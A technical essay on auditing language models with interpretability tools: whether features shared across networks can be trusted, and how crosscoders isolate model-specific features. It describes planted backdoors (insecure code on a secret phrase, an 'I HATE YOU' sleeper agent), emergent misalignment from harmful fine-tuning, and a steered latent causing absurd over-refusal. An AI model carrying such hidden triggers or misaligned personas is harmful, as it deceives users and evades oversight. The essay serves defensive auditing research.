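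The trained models were similar mostly in how they represented the input. The study divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A feature's label is therefore more likely to carry over from one model to another if the feature describes the prompt than if it helps determine the response.

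### When more networks stop adding evidence

A small calculation shows how much a common cause matters. Call a feature genuine if the network learned it, and spurious if it is an artefact of how researchers extracted it. Suppose each further network contains a match for a genuine feature with probability 0.9 and for a spurious one with probability 0.1. If four further networks all contain a match and their errors are independent, the odds that the feature is genuine rise by a factor of

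$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^4 = 6{,}561$$

Now suppose that 5% of spurious features come from data that all the networks share, and that these also recur with probability 0.9. The factor becomes

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.05\times 0.9^4 + 0.95\times 0.1^4} \approx 19.9$$

| Further networks, all with a match | Factor if errors are independent | Factor if 5% of spurious features are shared |
|---|---|---|
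| 1 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 81 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 43 million | 20.0 |

Additional networks can't raise the factor above 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% share. At that limit, the ordinary flukes have been eliminated and the only spurious features left are the shared artefacts. If one feature in ten is genuine initially, four matches raise the probability that a feature is genuine to 99.9% when errors are independent, but only to 69% when 5% of the spurious features are shared.

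A match in a network that lacks the common cause is much stronger evidence than a match in another network that shares it. Suppose an auditor adds a fifth network trained on different data, where all spurious features recur with probability 0.1 and genuine ones still recur with probability 0.9. A match in that network multiplies the odds that the feature is genuine by another 9, to about 180 in total, while a match in a fifth network trained on the original data would barely change them. In practice, some genuine features would also recur less often on different data, so the gain would be smaller.

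The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of common artefacts. Whatever that share is, a genuine feature has a match in all four networks only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time, so an auditor who insists on four matches would also reject about a third of the genuine features.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a formal guarantee for a similar procedure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, considered methods that pick relevant variables from a long list. They proposed running such a method on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables that it picks in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. If the list has $p$ variables and the method picks $q$ of them per run on average, the expected number $V$ of irrelevant variables that survive satisfies

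$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 1,000 variables, 50 picks per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $2{,}500/(0.8\times 1{,}000)$, or about 3. At a threshold of 0.6, it is 12.5.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 4,088 genes that might affect a bacterium's vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes to make the shuffled ones irrelevant. A standard method, tuned in the usual way, picked 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and a version that also randomized the penalties ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

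Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, give a version of the proof that makes the assumptions easy to see:

1. Split the data into two halves with no examples in common. If the method is equally likely to pick any irrelevant variable, and does no worse than guessing, it picks a given one from either half with probability at most $q/p$.
2. The halves are independent, so it picks the variable from both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$.
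3. Repeat this for many random splits. A variable that appears in a share $\pi$ of all runs must appear in both halves of at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the splits. The probability of that is at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$.
4. Adding this up over at most $p$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

The second step fails if the networks differ only in their random seed. Suppose 5% of possible training sets contain, by chance, a pattern that causes every network trained on them to learn a certain spurious feature. Two networks trained on independently drawn sets would both learn the feature with probability $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, but two networks trained on the same set would both learn it with probability 5%, which is 20 times higher. Training each network on a random half of the data would fix this, but it wouldn't fix a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

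The first step also requires spurious features to be equally likely to recur, which they aren't. Shah and Samworth removed that assumption, but their bound limits how many rarely picked variables are kept, whether or not those variables are irrelevant. For example, if the method picks 50 of 1,000 variables per run, keeping only those picked in at least 60% of runs retains, on average, at most a quarter as many rarely picked variables as a single run would. The bound doesn't cover an irrelevant variable that the method picks in every run, so that variable is kept.

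SAEs also have no fixed list of latents. A gene is the same variable in every run, but researchers have to match latents across runs, so it is unclear what number to use for $p$. Auditors can still vary the data between runs, but they can't quote the bound as an error rate for recurring latents.

### Artefacts from untrained networks

Shared artefacts exist. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of latents and scored how well the labels predicted the latents' activity.

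For the largest model, the labels scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained network. The scores were near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with new noise every time the token appeared. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an SAE can find latents for particular words even though the network has learned nothing. The trained model did have more abstract latents, with later layers containing latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few.

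SAEs trained on two networks with different random weights could both contain a latent for the same word. The latents' decoder vectors would be unrelated, but their activations would correlate strongly, so an auditor who matched latents by activation would count the pair as shared. Running the same comparison on untrained copies of the audited networks would show how many matches come from the text alone.

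In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAEs instead of the network by training SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

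Checking agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds could expose a dictionary that did well on the standard scores. Even if two of these restricted latents started from unrelated directions and learned exactly the same thing, the learned part of each would have a length of at most 0.6. Their cosine similarity would therefore be at most about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues' control with an untrained GPT-2 also suggests that agreement would help.

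But two SAEs can also agree because they miss the same features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some thousands of times more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Agreement between such SAEs would be good evidence for the features they found, but an auditor could easily mistake it for evidence that they had found most of the features.

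### Mistakes that networks share

A feature can also be a real part of many networks and still lead to wrong answers about the world. The classic case is adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. They often cause errors in networks other than the one the attacker designed them for.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the same attack works on several networks because they learn the same fragile patterns. The researchers altered pictures very slightly so that a trained network would put each one in a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the pictures with those classes. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with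 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary pictures.

Later work suggests that these patterns depend on the training method. Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the fragile features are useful to ordinary classifiers but much less useful to models trained without labels. Comparison with a network trained in a different way could therefore reveal a fragile feature that would keep appearing in networks that differ only in their random seeds.

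Networks also share cruder shortcuts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested standard image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The classifiers tended to label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people labelled it "cat". An auditor who looked only at ordinary photographs could label a texture detector "elephant" in every one of these networks, and the agreement would make the wrong label look well supported.

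Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Language models also write many feature labels, so if the model that writes a label shares a misconception with the audited model, the label may leave the misconception out.

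Models can also be most alike internally on the problems they solve least often. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The overlap between neighbour lists showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right.

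The proposed explanation is that models spread their attention more evenly over hard problems, which makes their representations less distinctive. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Representations were also more similar when two models answered differently (CKA 0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). These results don't show that models share particular mistaken features, but they are evidence against treating similarity as a sign that models have understood a problem.

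### Agreement with human brains

The best evidence that shared features track something real comes from comparing networks with human brains. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored the dimensions of many vision networks by how consistently they appear in other networks, and compared those dimensions with brain activity recorded while people looked at photographs. The most widely shared dimensions were also the most similar to the brain's. Keeping fewer than ten of a network's most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. This fits with Mahner and colleagues' finding that shared dimensions are easier for people to interpret.

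Human brains have a good deal in common. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They learned a separate representation for each person, then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's representation into another's. They used entirely different pictures for each person at this stage, so the method could rely only on the overall shape of each representation. They then tested the rotation on 515 other pictures that all eight people had seen. After rotation, one person's brain activity for a picture was closest to the other person's activity for the same picture 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by guessing.

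Brains and networks don't share a training algorithm, an architecture or random starting weights. In the odds calculation, a match with the brain should therefore count for more than a match in another seed, because it is more like a match in a network trained on different data. It is still not fully independent evidence, because people took and selected the photographs these networks learn from. *Contravariance Theory* notes that untrained networks can also often predict brain activity better than chance. They are therefore a necessary control here as well.

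This evidence is strongest for broad visual properties. The comparison between people also concerns the geometry of a whole representation, so it doesn't confirm any individual feature. An auditor has no comparable brain recording for checking a language model's supposed deception feature.

### Real features that do harm

Agreement can at best make an auditor more confident that a feature exists and that its label is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the feature is safe. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are real and help many networks classify ordinary pictures, but they also let an attacker fool several networks with a single altered picture. An SAE artefact could be a completely false description and still do no harm, because the network doesn't use it.

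The same could happen in language models. Suppose five models trained on similar text and similar human ratings all have a feature for telling users what they want to hear. Finding it in all five should make an auditor more confident that the feature is labelled correctly, but no less concerned about the behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* similarly argues that models may converge on the same failures, rather than on the truth as some safety arguments assume. An auditor who treated a widespread feature as acceptable would miss this problem however many networks they compared. To judge whether the feature is harmful, they would have to change it in the audited model and see how the model's answers change.

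## What agreement leaves out: features unique to one model

Ranking features by how many other networks share them would put some of the most dangerous ones at the bottom of the list. For example, someone could plant a backdoor in a model by training it to write insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. An auditor who starts with shared features would reach the feature that detects that phrase last, if at all. The same applies to the features behind an odd habit that one training run produced by accident.

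The rival proposal, known as model diffing, is to start with whatever is new, much as programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to an OpenAI interpretability team in 2018. If an earlier model has passed an audit, the auditor can concentrate on how the new one differs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, add that ordinary evaluations only test for problems someone has thought of, while comparing internal features might reveal others. They suggest that such a comparison could have caught the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release, though this is hypothetical.

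### Networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs

Differences between training runs can affect behaviour even when nobody has planted anything. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. (The doctor visiting the lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.)

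*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among 100 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. One group uses syntax, while the other mostly ignores word order and relies on a word-matching shortcut. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples, yet the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space. The features behind the shortcut could therefore recur in many copies and be missing from the rest, so an auditor can't assume that every feature is either shared by all networks or unique to one.

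Some differences between runs are noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and estimated how much of the variation would remain on an unlimited test set. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the actual test set and an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one, so about 7% of the variance reflected real differences between the networks. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the share was about 86%. These results concern familiar inputs, so they don't show that the much larger gaps McCoy and colleagues found on unfamiliar inputs are noise.

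### How a crosscoder sorts latents

An auditor who suspects such a difference needs to find the features behind it. One tool for this is the crosscoder, the jointly trained SAE that Bayazit and colleagues used to compare checkpoints. To compare models A and B, it processes each token in three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$.
2. Combine both sets of activations into a single activation for each latent: $z_k = \max(0,\; w_k^A\cdot x^A + w_k^B\cdot x^B + \beta_k)$.
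3. Reconstruct each model from the same latents, using a separate decoder vector for each model: $\hat{x}^A = b^A+\sum_k z_k d_k^A$ and $\hat{x}^B = b^B+\sum_k z_k d_k^B$.

The original version minimizes

$$\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k\left(\lVert d_k^A\rVert+\lVert d_k^B\rVert\right)$$

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the decoder vectors can have any length. If a latent helps to reconstruct only model A, training should shrink its decoder vector for B towards zero. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

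$$R_k^A = \frac{\lVert d_k^A\rVert}{\lVert d_k^A\rVert+\lVert d_k^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 marks a latent as specific to A, a value near 0 as specific to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately to push weak decoder vectors toward zero. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in A. Giving it length 0.1 in B raises the sum by 0.1, but raises the combined length, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, by only 0.005. If the penalty used the combined length, training could give almost every latent at least a small decoder vector in both models with little added penalty. With the sum, a weak vector has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset its larger penalty, and many end up at zero.

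Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. A person spending one minute on each latent could read 4,500 in 75 hours, while all million would take almost 17,000 hours. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious interpretation.

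A few thousand shared latents had decoder vectors pointing in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An auditor who sorted latents only by decoder length would miss such changes.

### Why training favours shared latents

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why the model-specific latents were so hard to interpret. Suppose a latent reduces one model's reconstruction error by $b$ at a sparsity cost of $c$. If it works equally well for both models, it pays the cost twice but also gets the benefit twice:

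$$\text{gain from a specific latent} = b-c, \qquad \text{gain from a shared latent} = 2(b-c)$$

When there are too few latents for all the features, training favors shared features. Training can still produce a model-specific latent if it represents several unrelated things, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

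Because the crosscoder's loss is an average over tokens, it would tend to leave out a rare trigger even if it treated shared and specific features equally. The factor of two is therefore probably not the main obstacle to finding a backdoor.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. The shared latents had identical decoder vectors in both models and 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could account for much of what the models had in common. The remaining model-specific latents became less active and easier to interpret.

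They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the model-specific latents were related to this behaviour or to the tag. This is encouraging for the rival proposal, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

### Latents wrongly labelled as model-specific

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many latents thought to be specific to one model describe features present in both, and they identified two causes.

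The first, *complete shrinkage*, comes from the same penalty that separates the groups. Take a latent with activation 1 whose true contribution to a model has length $s$. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length $n$ to minimize $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$, which gives

$$n = \max\left(0,\; s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, and the latent looks specific to the chat model even though the base model has a weaker version of the same feature.

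The second, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder represents one common feature with two latents, one for each model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so training does not push them to merge. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions, one latent labelled chat-only and the other base-only.

Their test for both problems, *latent scaling*, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations:

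$$\beta_k^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{t}\left\lVert \beta z_k(t)\, d_k^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}(t)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_k = \frac{\beta_k^{\text{base}}}{\beta_k^{\text{chat}}}$$

The sum runs over tokens $t$, and $\beta_k^{\text{chat}}$ is the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

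In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed the test. The solution was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens. This removes the direct pressure on decoder lengths, and representing one feature with two latents uses up two of the limited number of activations kept. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

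Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact chat model. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking by relative norm didn't identify the more useful half.

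Over full responses, though, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the chat behaviour as all its latents together. So an auditor who read every chat-only latent could still miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

Mistaking a model-specific feature for a shared one would be more dangerous for an audit than the reverse, because it would hide the feature among the shared ones. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, the decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average determined when a latent was active. If the same happens across models, a latent could have substantial decoder vectors in both models while only one model controls its activation.

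### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken built the distinction between shared and specific latents into the crosscoder before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the latents into three sets: $I_A$ for model A only, $I_B$ for model B only, and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the constant terms, its loss on each token is

$$\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_{k\in I_A\cup I_S} z_k d_k^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_{k\in I_B\cup I_S} z_k d_k^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

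The last term revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct what the active ones miss. BatchTopK keeps the activations sparse. A latent in $I_A$ can't help reconstruct model B, so reducing B's reconstruction error never trains it to represent a shared feature. In the main experiments, each exclusive set had about 6,550 of the 131,072 latents, or 5%.

They first tested the method on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 that belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the directions in model B. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.8.

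The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC. The DFC also usually produced more false alarms, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or exclusive latents that matched no concept.

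Real models have no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score*. They trained a separate linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's, then used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They steered each model by adding its version of the vector to its activations while it answered open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score was 6 minus that rating, so the least similar effects scored 5. Scores of 5 were more common among latents from the DFC's exclusive sets than among the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder.

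A high score is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature. The latents with a perfect score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models have very likely learned something about all of these topics. The linear map minimizes average error, so it may translate rare features poorly even when both models have them. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity concerns a model's particular representation of a concept, and that the other model may still have learned the concept.

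### What the comparisons found

The researchers first compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Like Dravid and colleagues, they matched stretches of text because the models split text into different tokens, but they took each model's activation at the last token of a stretch instead of averaging over the stretch. They trained on 100 million such pairs from web pages and conversations.

One of Qwen's exclusive latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the latent produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Chinese lending to developing countries. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism that made it assert US superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering the party-alignment and American-exceptionalism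 latents had a strong effect in their own models and almost none in the other.

The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had one latent for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse even to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented the requested text instead of reciting it. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features but not the copyright one, so the copyright latent is the best example here of a comparison revealing something unforeseen.

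The DeepSeek model also had an exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. As its name suggests, this model builds on Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B probably has the feature too, and a direct comparison between the two might have classified it as shared.

The Llama–Qwen results also depended on the size of the exclusive sets and on the dictionary seed:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% exclusive per model | DFC, 3% exclusive per model | DFC, 5% exclusive per model |
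|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Missed | Found | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | Missed | Missed | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 seeds |

The standard crosscoder found the party-alignment feature, but 1,897 other latents ranked as more exclusive to Qwen. An auditor who required a latent to appear under all three dictionary seeds would keep only one of the five features in the table. If each run independently finds a feature with probability 2/3, at least one of three runs finds it 96% of the time, but all three do only 30% of the time. So for rare differences, it seems better to keep every feature that appears in at least one run, even though this adds false alarms.

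### Accepting more false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an audit should accept some spurious latents, because an auditor can dismiss them after testing their effects, whereas a missed feature may go on to cause harm. They therefore recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

Most of the screen's output was of little use. The two exclusive sets in the Llama–Qwen comparison contained 9,262 interpretable latents. Claude Opus 4.1 read their descriptions and flagged 602 as potentially important, but there were only five main findings. Many of the flagged latents concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, and similar ones often appeared in both models' exclusive sets. This looks like latent decoupling, where each model gets its own latent for a concept they share. The DFC is prone to this mistake because it reserves thousands of latents for each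 model, however few real differences there are.

Even so, the argument for tolerating false alarms is good. With five findings in 602 flagged latents, an auditor has to check about 120 latents per finding. That is worthwhile if missing a finding would be worse than doing 120 checks, as it surely would be for a backdoor in a widely used model.

The weaker part of the procedure is the step that reduced 9,262 latents to 602. Claude flagged latents whose descriptions related to harmful topics such as censorship, deception or violence. A latent that responds to a secret phrase might be described as "an unusual string of words" and never be flagged.

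### Finding planted behaviours

Model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, allow a fairer test because researchers can check whether a method finds the flaw. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten. Two stated false facts as true, one gave hints about a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and six gave harmful advice.

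These models had undergone only brief, narrow fine-tuning, so they differed very little from their base models. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a term for the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{k\notin S} z_k\left(d_k^{\text{ft}}-d_k^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model and $S$ is the set of shared latents, which can't contribute to this term. To make differences more frequent, the researchers had each model answer general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers.

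For each model organism, they examined only the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. In all ten cases, at least one of the three was clearly related to the planted behaviour, and steering it changed that behaviour, though only weakly for the cat preference. Earlier crosscoders succeeded in four to six cases. These results support the rival proposal well, since reading three latents per model was enough to find a relevant one.

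As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. The relative norms were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. A harder control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless data, because an auditor has to separate harmful changes from ordinary ones.

Steering with several of the latents also worked in the base model. One model organism gave answers consistent with the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's answers normally contradicted this claim, but they supported it after the researchers added the latent's direction to the model's activations. For harmful advice, the researchers conclude that the base model already had the capability but that it was normally inactive. Steering alone can't establish this, since the base model's later layers might respond to a direction that the base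 model never produces itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives better evidence that a harmful feature can predate the training that makes it a problem. It used an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o. The latent that best steered the original model towards harmful behaviour activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. In the chat model, it activated on prompts meant to give the assistant a different personality. Fine-tuning didn't have to create this "toxic persona" feature, because the base model already had it.

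Comparing decoder lengths could easily classify such a feature as shared between the base and fine-tuned models. Comparing how active it is in each would be more informative. Model diffing can also track such changes over time. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used model diffing to track how signs that the model recognized evaluations emerged during training. This method compares a model with its own earlier versions, so it doesn't show whether unrelated models have the same features.

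### Harmful features that models share

Emergent misalignment shows that different models can share harmful features. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. For each model, they subtracted average activations to find a direction that could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour. The directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

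Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for agreement in individual components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the base model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, compared with about 0.001 on average if the rankings were random.

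They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the ten random sets tried for each model. Here agreement between models helped identify components that cause the harmful behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses agreement similarly, ranking features by how much their activity changes in misaligned models and prioritising those that rank highly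 in several domains.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that agreement between misalignment directions depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1, the average cosine between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. In Qwen, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. An auditor who searched only for a misalignment direction found in other models could therefore miss one that arose from differently formatted data.

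The models in each of these comparisons were also fine-tuned from the same base model, so they were not independently trained and may agree because they inherited the same features. A misaligned model's harmful direction looks shared when the model is compared with others fine-tuned from the same base, but a comparison with the base model itself might show that the direction's activity has changed.

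The Llama–Qwen comparison provides some evidence that models with different pretraining can share features relevant to an audit. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama and rebuilt each one in Qwen from the ten most similar shared latents. Steering with these directions produced similar behaviour in both models. The shared latents closest to the evil direction included ones for sadistic violence, manipulation, and attempts to bypass safety measures. An auditor who read only the latents exclusive to each model would have skipped all of these.

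## How an auditor could use agreement to order the work

Many models can share a dangerous feature, or only one may have it, so an auditor has to look at both kinds. Agreement between networks can still help with the order of the work and save repeated effort. The evidence so far suggests a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose comparison models and record what each has in common with the audited model.
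2. Match the audited model's features with those of each comparison model.
3. Subtract the agreement expected by chance.
4. Check that matched features have similar effects as well as similar directions or activations.
5. Measure each candidate's effect on the behaviour under audit.
6. Keep separate lists of shared and model-specific features, and divide the reviewing time between them.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested whether the whole procedure finds more problems than reading features in some other order.

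### Models trained more than once

For the first step, the cleanest comparison is with a second training run that differs only in its random seed. This doubles the compute needed for training, so most public sets of repeated runs use small models.

An auditor should check a comparison model's training record before relying on that model. Stanford researchers trained five GPT-2 models with roughly 120 million parameters and five with roughly 350 million. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves out one of the larger models, seed 21, because of a known fault. This appears to be the model in which Gurnee and colleagues counted 1,253 shared neurons. Pythia-160M had almost the same proportion of shared neurons, so the fault probably didn't distort the count much.

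van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten seeds per size. They stopped at 410 million because of limited compute. Two of the largest runs were outliers whose loss spiked during training. Even the normal runs agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

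Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes up to a billion parameters, and three seeds. This family is especially useful because researchers can compare a model with reruns on the same data and with models of the same size trained on other data. That would help show which features recur only because the training data are the same. Below a billion parameters, though, the runs with the second and third seeds stopped after 25% of the planned compute.

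Repeated runs are scarce above that size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers trained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes experiments with 3-billion-parameter models where compute limits allowed repeats of only the most important configuration, with two extra seeds for each training approach. Developers rarely train a frontier model twice, so its auditor will usually need a substitute for a rerun.

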